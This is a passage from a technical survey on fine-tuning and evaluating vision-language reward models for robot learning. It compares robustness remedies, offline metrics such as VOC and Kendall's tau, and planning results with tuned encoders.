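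All of these training sets had at least about 20,000 images. For smaller sets, Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues, in which training only a head on a frozen encoder could outperform full fine-tuning, even on familiar data, when there were very few examples. With more than 30 examples per class, full fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets.

A goal-similarity reward seems less exposed to this problem because, in place of a random head, it uses the goal's embedding, which pretraining has already aligned with the images. But full fine-tuning can reduce accuracy on shifted images even with a good starting head. When Goyal and colleagues initialized their classifiers from CLIP's text embeddings, full fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered that accuracy from 58.7 to 54.8 percent.

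### Averaging the weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed a remedy that needs no extra training. After tuning, take each weight of the original model, $\theta_0$, and the same weight of the tuned model, $\theta_1$, and use a mixture:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

The averaged model is the original at α = 0 and the tuned one at α = 1. The original, a large CLIP model, scored 76.6 percent on ImageNet and 73.4 percent on five shifted versions of it, which included sketches, sculptures and objects in unusual settings. Full tuning on ImageNet raised the first score to 86.2 percent but lowered the second to 68.6 percent. Averaging the two models equally gave 86.8 and 76.9 percent, better than either model on both measures.

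It is surprising that averaging the weights of the original and tuned models works, because averaging two networks trained separately from random starting points gives a network that does no better than guessing. A tuned model seems to stay close enough to its original that every weighted average of the two also works, though Wortsman and colleagues do not establish why. When only a linear head has changed, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. The two models tend to make different mistakes, and each has a wider margin between its top two answers on the kind of data it handles better, so its answer tends to determine the averaged output when they disagree on that data.

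In their experiments, switching between two learning rates changed accuracy by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on shifted data. Someone who tunes with a small set of labels from one environment, and checks only that environment, would not notice such a loss.

### Keeping the pretraining objective

Goyal and colleagues argued that the trouble starts with the change of training objective. Standard tuning replaces CLIP's task of matching images to captions with the task of choosing a class. Their method turns each label into a caption, such as "a photo of a lemon", and simply continues the original training of both encoders. For a batch of $N$ pairs, with $f_i$ and $g_i$ as the embeddings of image $i$ and its caption, scaled to length 1, the loss is

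$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{f_i\cdot g_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_i\cdot g_j}} + \log\frac{e^{f_i\cdot g_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j\cdot g_i}}\right]$$

The first term rewards picking the right caption for each image, and the second rewards picking the right image for each caption. Goyal and colleagues compared this method with the other remedies on the same CLIP model, so their results are the most useful single set from this period. The last column adds weight averaging to each method, with the mixture chosen on familiar data.

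| Method | ImageNet | Shifted sets | Shifted sets, with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 68.3 | 58.7 | – |
| Head only | 79.9 | 57.2 | 58.3 |
| Full tuning | 81.4 | 54.8 | 61.3 |
| Head first, then everything | 81.8 | 60.5 | 61.8 |
| Pretraining objective | 82.6 | 60.2 | 63.2 |

Training a head on a frozen encoder also lowered accuracy on the shifted sets, from 58.7 to 57.2 percent, so freezing the encoder doesn't fully protect a reward if the user trains a head on top. Fine-tuning with the pretraining objective did best overall, though it beat the head-first method on shifted data only after averaging. It also did best in the tumour test, reaching 74.5 percent with 32 images.

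Nobody has a good explanation for why the objective matters so much. In a two-class task, many captions in a batch are identical, so the loss pushes images away from correct captions, but removing those comparisons made the tumour results 1.3 points worse.

Whatever the explanation, this method is practical for rewards because the tuned model still outputs the cosine similarity between an image and a sentence. It can therefore replace the original model in a goal-similarity reward without other changes. The fine-tuning in *LIV*, described earlier, uses a similar idea with robot videos.

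### Work since 2025

Both remedies are now standard baselines, and *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) compares its own method with them. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), weight averaging and fine-tuning with the pretraining objective both beat untuned CLIP on average across three shifted test sets. But on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because an older network misclassified them, untuned CLIP scored 50.1 percent and full tuning 36.6, while the two remedies recovered most of the loss, scoring 47.6 and 48.1. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) tested four CLIP models and likewise found that no existing method fully restored the original accuracy on shifted data for all four.

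The picture for smaller training sets is more favourable to tuning. Wang, Liu and Kong (2025), in *Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language Model Adaptation*, used 16 images per ImageNet class and varied how much of CLIP they tuned:

| What they tuned | ImageNet | Shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.8 | 57.2 |
| Linear classifier only | 73.9 | 60.0 |
| Top four blocks of the image encoder | 74.3 | 61.2 |
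| Whole image encoder | 72.8 | 61.3 |
| Both encoders, with the pretraining objective | 74.3 | 58.2 |

Every form of tuning improved both columns. The pretraining objective lost the advantage on shifted data that it had in Goyal and colleagues' work, at least when it was used to tune all the layers. Wang and colleagues credit careful settings, especially a higher learning rate for the classifier than for the encoder. This fits the distortion argument, since a classifier that learns quickly pulls the features towards a bad solution for less time.

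Fine-tuning on 16 examples per class takes 16,000 labelled images on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A reward that distinguishes success from failure has only two classes, so it would use 32 examples. Images from 1,000 classes probably constrain an encoder much better than images of a single object, such as a drawer, so I would not expect the gains on shifted data to carry over fully to reward encoders.

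Farina, Mancini and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models in Two Stages*, tested classes left out of the training set, which is closer to tuning a reward encoder on one task and using it on another. They trained CLIP with 16 images per class on some types of aircraft and, in a second experiment, on some kinds of texture, then tracked its accuracy on the remaining classes. Accuracy on seen and unseen classes rose together until a breakpoint, after which seen classes kept improving and unseen ones got worse. Accuracy on seen classes was measured on new images, so this was not ordinary overfitting. The same pattern appeared with LoRA and with two methods that adjust even fewer weights. One of those two, which changes only the scale and offset of each normalisation layer, reached the breakpoint far later than LoRA did.

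Farina and colleagues tune the encoder briefly, freeze it before the breakpoint, and spend the remaining training on a linear classifier. Kumar and colleagues recommend the reverse order, but they start from a random head, which needs fixing first. Farina and colleagues start from CLIP's text embeddings, so the two recommendations do not really conflict. The breakpoint is hard to find in practice. Accuracy on the seen classes keeps rising through it, so a user with labels for only one task cannot detect it.

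A more cautious option is to keep CLIP's original scores and add a correction to them. *Training-Only Heterogeneous Image-Patch-Text Graph Supervision for Advancing Few-Shot Learning Adapters* (2026) keeps the encoder frozen and adds a second set of scores, which is based on the few examples and multiplied by a constant. Average accuracy over ImageNet and four shifted versions of it rose from 59.1 to 63.1 percent, but part of that gain is on familiar images because the average includes ImageNet itself.

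### A robotics case

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Any2Act*, report a similar pattern on a real robot, though for a policy rather than a reward. Their model watches a demonstration and then performs the same task in a new scene. They pretrained it on robot demonstrations, then fine-tuned it to follow videos of people and recordings made with a handheld gripper, using 200 pairs of demonstrations from 20 tasks for each. They compared tuning all 2.46 billion weights with training small low-rank adapters similar to LoRA. The table gives success rates in percent, first for human videos and then for the handheld gripper.

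| Model | Tasks in the 200 pairs | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 19.0 / 24.5 | 29.3 / 12.3 |
| Full tuning | 58.3 / 78.0 | 9.3 / 13.5 |
| Adapters | 62.8 / 75.5 | 49.3 / 46.3 |

Full tuning and adapters performed about equally well on tasks from the training pairs. On new tasks, full tuning did much worse than the frozen model with human videos and about the same with the gripper, while adapters did far better than either. Testing only on the training tasks would not have shown this difference.

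The result does not show that training only a small number of weights is enough protection. The adapters in *Any2Act* apply only to the part of the input that comes from the demonstration, so the model processes the robot's own camera view with its original weights. Ordinary LoRA has no such restriction, and it hurt performance on unseen classes in the experiments of Farina and colleagues. Ren and colleagues did not test low-rank adapters without the restriction, so we can't tell how much the restriction and the small number of trainable weights each contributed.

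### A fixed test set and a policy that chooses

These results apply only partly to rewards. A classifier needs to score the right class highest for each image, while a reward's scores must be comparable between images. Much of a reward's usefulness comes from distinguishing images within a class, such as those with the gripper near the handle from those with it across the room. A tuned encoder could correctly classify every frame as "open" or "shut" and still give a robot no guidance on how to get from one to the other.

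The larger difference is in how the images are chosen. A classifier's accuracy is an average over a fixed test set, while a reward is computed on states chosen by a policy that is being trained to maximise it. Suppose an encoder scores 99 out of 100 possible final states correctly but gives the highest score to the remaining one, which is a failure. Its accuracy on those states is 99 percent, but a policy that finds that failure state will go there every time and never do the task.

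In the linear model of Kumar and colleagues, this distinction disappears because the average squared error on shifted data equals the largest squared error over a bounded set of inputs. Deep networks do not have this property. *The Geometry of Robustness* reports results for untuned CLIP, the fully tuned model, and the models from both remedies on images altered specifically to mislead the model. All four scored 0.00 percent on these images, compared with between 68 and 83 percent on ordinary ImageNet images. This is an extreme case because a robot cannot set individual pixels, but a policy that exploits a reward encoder does the same kind of search over the states the robot can reach.

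Tuning the reward also changes which states a policy trained on it will visit. Comparing the tuned and original encoders on the same recorded frames can therefore miss errors in states that a policy trained on either reward would reach.

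## Offline tests of reward scores before and after adaptation

Testing a reward by training a policy takes hours on a real robot, while scoring a recorded video takes seconds, so researchers can try a reward on thousands of recordings from scenes and robots that no single laboratory has. Most of the evidence on whether an adapted reward works in new places comes from these offline tests. Their most popular measure, value-order correlation (VOC), makes some results look better than they are.

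### Seven scores for the same videos

Ziakas and Russo compared seven ways to score progress, five of them built on the same frozen CLIP model. Two of these five need no training: the plain similarity between frame and instruction, and Rocamonde and colleagues' version, which adds a neutral baseline sentence. The other three add trained layers to the CLIP features: a simple head that scores each frame alone, a recurrent head that carries a memory of 64 numbers from frame to frame, and VITA, which updates a small module during the video. The two methods not built on CLIP use Ma and colleagues' prompting method with Gemini 1.5 Pro, one with no example and the other with one example.

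The three trained methods all used the same 2,986 demonstrations for training, which show one type of robot arm picking up and placing objects in four toy kitchens. The test videos are 287 other demonstrations from those kitchens and nine sets of 100 or 200 successful videos from elsewhere. Some of the nine sets show folding, sweeping or stacking, which the training videos do not include. No method received labels from the new scenes. The experiment therefore measures how a reward transfers after a fairly large training run, not what fitting a reward to a few dozen local demonstrations would achieve.

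The table gives the VOC of each method. The last row is a plain average of the nine unfamiliar sets.

| Test videos | Similarity | With baseline sentence | Simple head | Prompt, no example | Prompt, one example | Recurrent head | VITA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar: pick and place | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.251 | 0.269 | 0.252 | 0.773 | 0.782 |
| New scene: pick and place | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.149 | 0.305 | 0.272 | 0.676 | 0.725 |
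| New scene: fold cloth, dark table | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.152 | 0.326 | 0.318 | 0.674 | 0.709 |
| New scene: fold cloth, folding table | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.162 | 0.331 | 0.387 | 0.693 | 0.658 |
| New scene: fold cloth, robot desk | 0.095 | 0.055 | 0.126 | 0.372 | 0.406 | 0.726 | 0.606 |
| New scene: sweep | −0.129 | −0.226 | 0.148 | 0.158 | 0.150 | 0.434 | 0.490 |
| New robot: pick and place | 0.042 | −0.041 | 0.149 | 0.258 | 0.211 | 0.856 | 0.820 |
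| New robot: stack blocks | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.099 | 0.254 | 0.277 | 0.667 | 0.708 |
| New robot and scene: stack blocks | 0.026 | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.212 | 0.249 | 0.674 | 0.698 |
| New robot and scene: use a drawer | 0.023 | 0.041 | 0.211 | 0.329 | 0.316 | 0.747 | 0.695 |
| Average, unfamiliar sets | 0.028 | 0.012 | 0.138 | 0.283 | 0.287 | 0.683 | 0.679 |

Plain similarity contains almost no information about the order of the frames, even in the familiar kitchens, although a larger CLIP model might do better than the small one used here. The simple head scores 0.251 in those kitchens, and its score drops by nearly half elsewhere. Ziakas and Russo gave it a projection eight times as large as VITA's and ten times as many training steps, so its weakness probably doesn't come from a lack of capacity.

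Both methods with a memory do far better and keep most of their score in new places. Ziakas and Russo point out that VITA beats the recurrent head on six of the ten sets, but the two are level on average, so the updates have no clear advantage here over an ordinary recurrent network.

### The test-time update, step by step

For each frame, VITA joins CLIP's embeddings of the image and the instruction into one list of 1,024 numbers, $z_t$. Three trained matrices, $P_K$, $P_V$ and $P_Q$, each compress this list to 64 numbers in a different way. The adaptation module $f$, a two-layer network with weights $\theta$, tries to turn the first compressed version into the second. Its error is

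$$\ell(\theta_{t-1}) = \big\|f(P_K z_t;\,\theta_{t-1}) - P_V z_t\big\|^2$$

One gradient step, with a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, makes the error a little smaller:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta_{t-1})$$

The module then processes the third version with its new weights $\theta_t$, and a fixed head $h$ turns the result into a progress score, $V_t = h(f(P_Q z_t;\,\theta_t))$. The module starts the next frame with $\theta_t$.

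Ziakas and Russo use progress labels only during the original training. They run the same updates on clips from the demonstrations, compare the resulting scores with the labels, and backpropagate the difference through the updates. This adjusts the matrices, the head and the starting weights until an update that improves the reconstruction also tends to bring the score closer to the label.

A toy example with single numbers shows how the weights come to hold a memory. Suppose $f$ multiplies its input by $\theta$, all three compressed versions of every frame equal 1, and $\theta$ starts at 0. Each step then moves $\theta$ a fifth of the way to 1, so the outputs for the first three frames are 0.2, 0.36 and 0.488. The score climbs even though the frames are identical, so in this example a robot that never moves would appear to make progress.

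Resetting $\theta$ after each frame would make the output 0.2 every time. When Ziakas and Russo tried this reset on the real system, VOC on the familiar videos fell from 0.782 to 0.192, below the simple head's score. Taking one averaged step over the whole video, or over the last eight frames, did no better. Nearly all of VITA's advantage therefore comes from what its weights accumulate as the video plays. VOC also depended on the step size. On validation videos, it was 0.78 with $\eta$ at 0.1, 0.45 at 0.01 and 0.30 at 1.

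### A clock gets a perfect score

Some of what accumulates could be elapsed time, which the labels encourage because each frame's label is its position in the demonstration. A reward that outputs only the fraction of the video elapsed, whatever the image shows, would give 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 for a five-frame attempt in which the robot never touches the drawer. Its VOC would be 1 on every video, successful or not. But every attempt would end with the same score, so Kendall's tau-a between attempts would be 0, and the reward would give a policy no information about which attempts went well.

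Ma and colleagues shuffle the frames for prompted models because of this problem. Failed and successful attempts had similar distributions of VOC values when the frames were in their natural order, but the two groups separated when the frames were shuffled.

The seven-way table is less fair than it looks. The prompted model got its frames in random order and had to work out the sequence from the pictures, while the recurrent head and VITA got theirs in the right order and could carry a count from one frame to the next. This difference accounts for an unknown part of the gap between 0.28 and 0.68. Gemini 1.5 Pro is also several generations old.

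Ziakas and Russo tested whether VITA was only tracking elapsed time. They took five sets of videos in which a heavily randomised controller attempts pick-and-place tasks in the familiar kitchens, and counted how often the expert videos had a higher average VOC than these. A score that tracked only time would give both groups a VOC of 1 and pass none of the five comparisons. VITA and the prompted models passed all five, the recurrent head and the simple head passed four, and the two untrained similarity scores passed two. So VITA responds to more than time. But the test is weak because it compares group averages and ignores the size of the difference. A reward has to score individual attempts, and many failed attempts can score well even when their group's average is below the experts'.

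### Choosing clips that discourage shortcuts

A shortcut, in this setting, is a pattern that predicts the label in the training videos without having much to do with the task. Demonstrations are full of them, because neighbouring frames are almost the same and a model can overfit to whatever the late frames usually look like. VITA's training rule tries to reduce this by using only unusual clips. It cuts each demonstration into all its runs of eight consecutive frames and gives each run $w$ the score

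$$s(w) = \sum_{v} \|w - v\|^2$$

where the sum covers all the other runs and the distance is between their CLIP features. Training then uses the eight runs with the highest scores.

A full search for the eight runs that differ most from one another would take too long, because an average demonstration has 69 frames and so 62 runs, which can form about 3.4 billion groups of eight. The faster score can select identical runs even when more varied ones are available. Suppose there are five runs, each reduced to one number, with values 0, 0, 0, 4 and 4, and we want to keep two. The full search would keep a 0 and a 4. Under the faster rule, each 0 scores 32 and each 4 scores 48, so both 4s are kept. The rule favours rare footage, which is often but not always varied.

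This rule seems to help in practice. VITA passed all five comparisons between expert and clumsy videos with the rule, four with randomly chosen runs, and at most two with every run included. Because the rule beat random choice by only one comparison, the experiment is mainly evidence against training on every run.

### Examples in the prompt

The mildest adaptation in these tests is adding one worked example to the prompt. In the table above, this raises the average on unfamiliar videos from 0.283 to 0.287 and lowers the score in the familiar kitchens. But the example always came from the toy kitchens, whichever scene the test video showed.

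Ma and colleagues tested examples from the target task itself. They used 250 household tasks for a two-armed robot, such as folding a dress or removing gears from a board, with two test videos per task. Without an example, the median VOC was 0.12. With one shuffled demonstration of the same task, it rose to 0.37, and the share of videos with a positive VOC went from just over 60 percent to 90 percent. On 13 tasks with more data, the average kept rising up to five examples, the most they tried. Examples from a different task helped less. Recordings of people doing the same task also helped.

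This is one of the few results here that are both few-shot and in-domain. The gain is real, but it is from a low starting point on a hard set, and the resulting correlation of 0.37 is still modest. Because the weights never change, the model loses nothing on other tasks, and removing the example restores the original reward.

Ma and colleagues also used VOC to detect whether an attempt had succeeded. If a model scores progress well, a successful attempt should give a high VOC and a confused one a low VOC, so they classified attempts with a VOC above 0.5 as successes. On simulated two-armed tasks, where about half the attempts had succeeded, this was right 71 percent of the time without an example and 75 percent with one. The example mainly reduced the number of attempts wrongly classified as successes, and the share of predicted successes that were real rose from 71 to 85 percent. For a reward,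 this matters more than missing fewer successes, because a policy can exploit failures that the reward scores as successes.

For the same reason, a low VOC is hard to interpret. It may reflect a poor model, a poor attempt, or a badly placed camera. DROID, a large collection of household robot videos, averaged −0.01, and Ma and colleagues found that the arm or the object was hidden from view in many of the low-scoring videos. A refusal to answer also counts as −1. For the RoboNet collection, Gemini averaged −0.85 and GPT-4o 0.24. VOC also depends on a task having one natural order, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, so it suits opening a drawer much better than stirring or wiping.

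VOC scores vary widely between papers, even on similar videos. For the prompting method on videos from the BridgeData collection, Ma and colleagues report 0.51 with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.64 with GPT-4o. Ziakas and Russo report between 0.16 and 0.37 on their selections from the second version of that collection, using a later release of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Liang and colleagues report 0.14 with GPT-5 mini. The papers use different videos, models and VOC formulas.

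### Learning the time without learning success

Liang and colleagues designed Robometer's training around failed attempts, for which progress labels are hard to define. They started from Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. In training, the model receives an instruction and two videos of eight frames each. It predicts progress and success for each frame of the first video, and predicts which video shows the task done better. Because the comparison requires only a ranking, training can include failed attempts without progress labels.

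Some video pairs show a better and a worse attempt at the same task. Others show two different tasks, only one of which matches the instruction, and the mismatched video gets a progress of 0. The rest pair a successful video with a copy in which part of the action runs backwards. Both videos in each pair have the same number of frames, so a score based only on elapsed time cannot distinguish them.

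Liang and colleagues trained three versions to see what the comparisons contribute, then tested them on recordings from three institutions, none of which were in the training data. The last column shows the average difference between the final scores of successful and failed attempts at the same task.

| Training | VOC | Kendall's tau | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
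| Comparisons added | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Comparisons and failed attempts added | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Judged by VOC, the three versions are practically the same. Yet the last one ranks attempts about twice as well as the first and separates success from failure four times as widely. (One small collection of 27 videos is an exception, because there the first version's VOC was only 0.20.)

Other models also had a much lower tau than VOC. On these recordings, TOPReward reached a VOC of 0.40 and a tau of 0.13. ReWiND, a small network that scores progress from frozen image and text features, reached a VOC of 0.51 and a tau of 0.01, although Liang and colleagues had retrained it on Robometer's million trajectories. Like the recurrent head and VITA, ReWiND uses a trained network to read a sequence of frozen features. Ziakas and Russo report no tau for either of those two models, so it is unclear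 whether they can rank attempts, despite their high VOC.

The fine-tuning test shows the flaw in VOC most clearly. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer on RoboFAC, a collection of 10,722 mostly simulated attempts at 16 tasks, of which 9,440 are failures. They tried both LoRA and full fine-tuning, then did the same with Qwen3-VL, a general model with no robot reward training.

| Measure | Robometer, zero-shot | Robometer, LoRA | Robometer, full fine-tuning | Qwen3-VL, LoRA | Qwen3-VL, full fine-tuning |
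|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 0.652 | 0.875 | 0.884 | 0.701 | 0.727 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.436 | 0.786 | 0.802 | 0.067 | 0.102 |
| Success minus failure | 0.141 | 0.271 | 0.302 | 0.005 | 0.008 |

After LoRA, the general model, Qwen3-VL, has a higher VOC than zero-shot Robometer. But its tau is close to zero, and its final scores for successes and failures differ by only 0.005, which is nearly what a score based only on elapsed time would give. The model learned to tell how far into a video a frame comes but almost nothing about whether the task was going well, even though seven in eight attempts in the collection were failures. Elapsed time is apparently much easier to learn than success. The table has no figures for Qwen3-VL before tuning, because its output layers started from random values, so it cannot show how much of the 0.70 VOC came from tuning.

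Tuning Robometer on the target data greatly improved every measure, and LoRA achieved almost all of that improvement. This took eight hours on one GPU and 500 steps of eight examples, so at most 4,000 examples. The improvement is the strongest evidence in these tests that in-domain adaptation improves a reward that was already good.

This is not few-shot evidence, because RoboFAC has about 80 successes and 590 failures per task, and Liang and colleagues did not repeat the test with fewer. They also did not test the tuned models on their other recordings, so we can't tell from these results whether tuning made Robometer worse at everything outside RoboFAC, as it often did with the image classifiers.

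### What happens when the data contain only successes

Most people who adapt a reward have demonstrations but few or no examples of failure. Lee and colleagues provide the best evidence on the effect of adapting with such data, using the benchmark on which they compared 22 models. The benchmark contains 2,831 recorded attempts by 14 kinds of robot, each with an instruction and a human-verified score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). A model's error is the average distance between its scores and the verified ones. If all five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2.

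Training on robot data reduced the error of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL from 0.892 to 0.665, the best result overall, and that of the 4-billion-parameter version from 1.032 to 0.845. The training set had about 45,000 examples. It included none of the test set's task descriptions but many of its robots and scenes, so the results show how well the models handle new instructions more than new robots or scenes.

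General models were not far behind. GPT-5 mini had an average error of 0.691 without any special training, while Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, had 0.906. Errors also varied widely between collections, so a user with a particular robot can't rely on the overall ranking. The best model overall had an error of 1.394 on recordings of one two-armed robot, and 0.890 on a set of kitchen tasks, compared with 0.495 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same tasks.

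The training data came from two sources. RoboArena, a set of policy trials on one type of robot, contains real failures with human scores. The other source, Open X-Embodiment, combines many collections and consists of successful demonstrations, so Lee and colleagues manufactured failures from it in two ways. They kept a video and changed its instruction, for example pairing a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot with the instruction to put it on a shelf. They also cut successful videos short. Then they trained the smaller model with and without these additions:

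| 4-billion-parameter model | Error, all recordings | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| Before robot training | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Trained without manufactured failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| With changed instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| With changed instructions and shortened videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Training without the manufactured failures improved the model on RoboArena but made it far worse overall than it had been before any training. A likely reason for the overall decline is that every training example from the other collections had a score of 5, so the model could learn to output 5 for any video that resembled them. This version scored best of the four on RoboArena, so testing on RoboArena alone would have favored it.

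The result involves thousands of videos, but the problem should be at least as bad with 20 demonstrations that all succeed, because nothing in such data separates recognizing the user's kitchen from recognizing that the task is done. Both remedies are easy to apply and also work on a small set. Before tuning, a user can shorten the demonstrations and pair them with the wrong instructions.

Benchmarks of this kind also give conflicting results. GPT-5 mini came second of 22 when Lee and colleagues asked it for one final score per attempt. When Liang and colleagues used it with shuffled frames to track progress, it had a VOC of 0.21 and a tau of 0.19, against 0.88 and about 0.5 for the two RoboReward models. They attribute its good result in the first test to the coarse five-point scale and the focus on the end of the video. A dense reward requires scoring every step of an attempt, which is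 evidently a different ability from judging the finished attempt.

### Whether offline scores predict trained policies

Lee and colleagues directly tested the link between a reward model's offline accuracy and policy success on three simulated tasks. They saved a reward model at several stages of its training, measured each version's error on held-out recordings, and trained policies with each version. The correlation between accuracy and policy success was 0.83. Since the versions came from the same model and the recordings from the same tasks, this supports using offline error to choose between versions of one reward. It is weaker support for comparing different kinds of rewards, or for using a score from one set of scenes to predict results in another.

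The evidence for VOC is mixed. Ma and colleagues used predicted progress to set how much weight a policy gave each step of its demonstrations on seven real two-armed robot tasks. On the two tasks where VOC was below 0.2, the weighting lowered success, from 6 to 4 out of ten trials on one and from 7 to about 4.7 on the other. On the five tasks where VOC was above 0.4, success rose on four and did not change on one.

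Ziakas and Russo used different rewards to train policies for ten simulated tasks on recorded expert demonstrations. VITA's reward gave an average return of 0.815 and the simulator's hand-written reward gave 0.779, with overlapping margins of error. But the other CLIP-based rewards all gave at least 0.746, even plain CLIP similarity, whose VOC on robot videos was close to zero. All the recorded actions came from experts, so a policy trained with a poor reward had few bad actions to learn.

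Recordings are well suited to measuring whether reward scores generalize across scenes, robots and tasks, because it is far easier to vary all three in recordings than in experiments with policies. Tests on recordings would reveal a loss like the one in Lee and colleagues' second row if they went outside the training environment, included failures, and compared scores between attempts. None of these studies has yet run such a test on an encoder tuned on a few dozen demonstrations. Even a side experiment by Liang and colleagues on a simulated benchmark used 1,709 demonstrations to update the weights, and the only results with a handful of examples come from prompting.

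Recorded attempts come from people, scripts or earlier policies, so they cannot show how a policy behaves while it is learning from the reward. The smaller RoboReward model ranked fourth of the 22 models on recorded attempts, but when Liang and colleagues used it to train a real robot, it often gave the maximum score when the robot handled the wrong object.

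## Planning experiments with encoders tuned on demonstrations

A planner tries many sequences of actions in a simulator or a prediction model, scores the outcomes with the reward, and carries out the actions that score best. This tests a reward harder than a fixed set of recordings does, because the planner can find states that the encoder scores too highly. Planning is also much quicker than reinforcement learning because it doesn't require training a policy.

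The *LIV* study used planning to compare frozen encoders with tuned versions of the same encoders, which the early zero-shot experiments had not done. Ma, Kumar and colleagues (2023) built the LIV encoder by training a CLIP model further on 90,000 captioned clips of people working in their kitchens. Fu and colleagues later used it as the base of FuRL. In an example from the published LIV code, one video frame scores 0.12 against "open microwave", −0.02 against "close microwave" and −0.10 against "wipe floor".

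Ma and colleagues acknowledge that these scores often fail on robots the encoder was not trained on. They therefore designed the training objective so that a user could also use it to tune the encoder on a small set of robot videos.

### The value-learning term

LIV builds on VIP, which treats each video as an attempt to reach its own last frame, with an imaginary reward of −1 per step. Let $c(o,g)$ be the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a frame $o$ and the last frame $g$, and let the frame's value be $V(o,g) = c(o,g)/(1-\gamma)$. Since each step costs 1, a frame's value should be one less than the discounted value of the next frame:

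$$V(o_t,g) + 1 - \gamma V(o_{t+1},g) = 0$$

The loss turns this rule into a training signal:

$$L_{\text{value}} = -(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(o_1,g)\big] + \log \mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\,V(o_t,g)+1-\gamma V(o_{t+1},g)}\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over clips. The first part raises the value of a clip's first frame. The second part limits this rise because it grows when a frame's value is higher than the next frame's value allows. The exponential gives the worst violations the most weight.

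If a video satisfied the rule exactly, substituting $c$ for $V$ would give $c_t + 1 = \gamma(c_{t+1} + 1)$. The last frame has a similarity of 1 with itself, so a frame $k$ steps earlier would have a similarity of $2\gamma^k - 1$. With γ = 0.98, that is 0.96 one step before the end, 0.63 ten steps before and −0.27 fifty steps before. The similarity would rise smoothly through the video and could serve as a measure of progress.

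### From value learning to image-text matching

A sentence $l$ can serve as the goal if its embedding replaces that of $g$. Ma and colleagues proved that this version is closely related to how CLIP learns to match images and captions.

Take videos that consist of one captioned image repeated, so that $o_t = o_{t+1} = g$. The exponent becomes $1 + (1-\gamma)V(g,l)$, which is $1 + c(g,l)$. The loss for one image and its caption is then

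$$-c(g,l) + \log \mathbb{E}_{g'}\big[e^{1+c(g',l)}\big] = -\log\frac{e^{c(g,l)}}{\mathbb{E}_{g'}\big[e^{c(g',l)}\big]} + 1$$

where $g'$ runs over the images in the dataset. Apart from the constant, this is a matching loss of the kind that CLIP uses, and it rewards picking the right image for each caption. In this sense, image-text matching is value learning on videos in which nothing happens.

The proof depends on $g'$ including images with other captions. If the average covered only the caption's own image, the loss would always be $-c + (1 + c) = 1$ and could not train the encoder. In the published pseudocode, the value term compares each clip only with its own goal, so a separate matching term must supply the mismatched pairs.

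The final tuning objective adds the image version of the value term to the matching term, with equal weight. The matching term places the sentence close to the last frame, and the value term arranges the earlier frames by how far they are from the last frame. Similarity to the sentence should therefore rise along the video. Ma and colleagues also used the sentence version of the value term in pretraining, where it seemed to help, but dropped it for tuning.

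### Why matching alone leaves the middle of a video unordered

Goyal and colleagues found that the best way to tune CLIP for image classification was to continue its original training. On robot videos, this means matching the last frame of each demonstration with its instruction. The loss omits the earlier frames, so it doesn't specify where the embedding of a half-open drawer should lie between those of a shut drawer and an open one. Tuning still changes the earlier frames' embeddings, because every frame passes through the same weights.

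Ma and colleagues plotted the similarity of each frame to the goal image and to the instruction on demonstrations from the simulated kitchen. After tuning with matching alone, the two curves nearly overlapped, but they were uneven and varied a lot between videos. After tuning with the LIV objective, both curves were nearly straight and ended in similar places. The plots use the same demonstrations as the tuning, so they do not show whether these results hold on new videos.

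### The planning results

One of the two environments is FrankaKitchen, in which a simulated robot arm opens a microwave, slides a cabinet, opens a door, turns on a stove and switches on a light. The planner generated 128 action sequences of 50 steps each and used the simulator itself to compute their outcomes. Because random actions rarely reach the right object, the search started from a fixed movement that brought the gripper close to it.

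The other environment, based on MetaWorld, has a drawer, a tap and two mugs on a table. The planner proposed 200 sequences of 20 steps, and a video model predicted the frames that would follow each one, so a failure can come from the video prediction as well as from the reward.

In both environments, a sentence specified the goal. The table gives success rates in percent. LOREL, an earlier method, is a classifier trained on data from the target environment to predict whether the change from the first frame to the current one completes an instruction.

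| Reward | FrankaKitchen | MetaWorld |
|---|---|---|
| LIV, frozen | 1.3 ± 0.8 | 29.7 ± 4.7 |
| LIV, tuned with the LIV objective | 20.0 ± 4.5 | 55.2 ± 5.5 |
| CLIP, frozen | 0.0 | 18.2 ± 4.4 |
| CLIP, tuned with the LIV objective | 15.2 ± 4.6 | 45.3 ± 2.5 |
| CLIP, tuned with its own objective | 3.2 ± 0.9 | 30.7 ± 3.3 |
| R3M, frozen | 8.8 ± 2.7 | 18.3 ± 7.7 |
| R3M, tuned with its own objective | 16.1 ± 4.2 | 43.9 ± 3.2 |
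| LOREL, trained from scratch | 9.6 ± 3.0 | 47.9 ± 3.2 |
| LOREL, starting from R3M | 16.8 ± 3.8 | 47.5 ± 12.7 |

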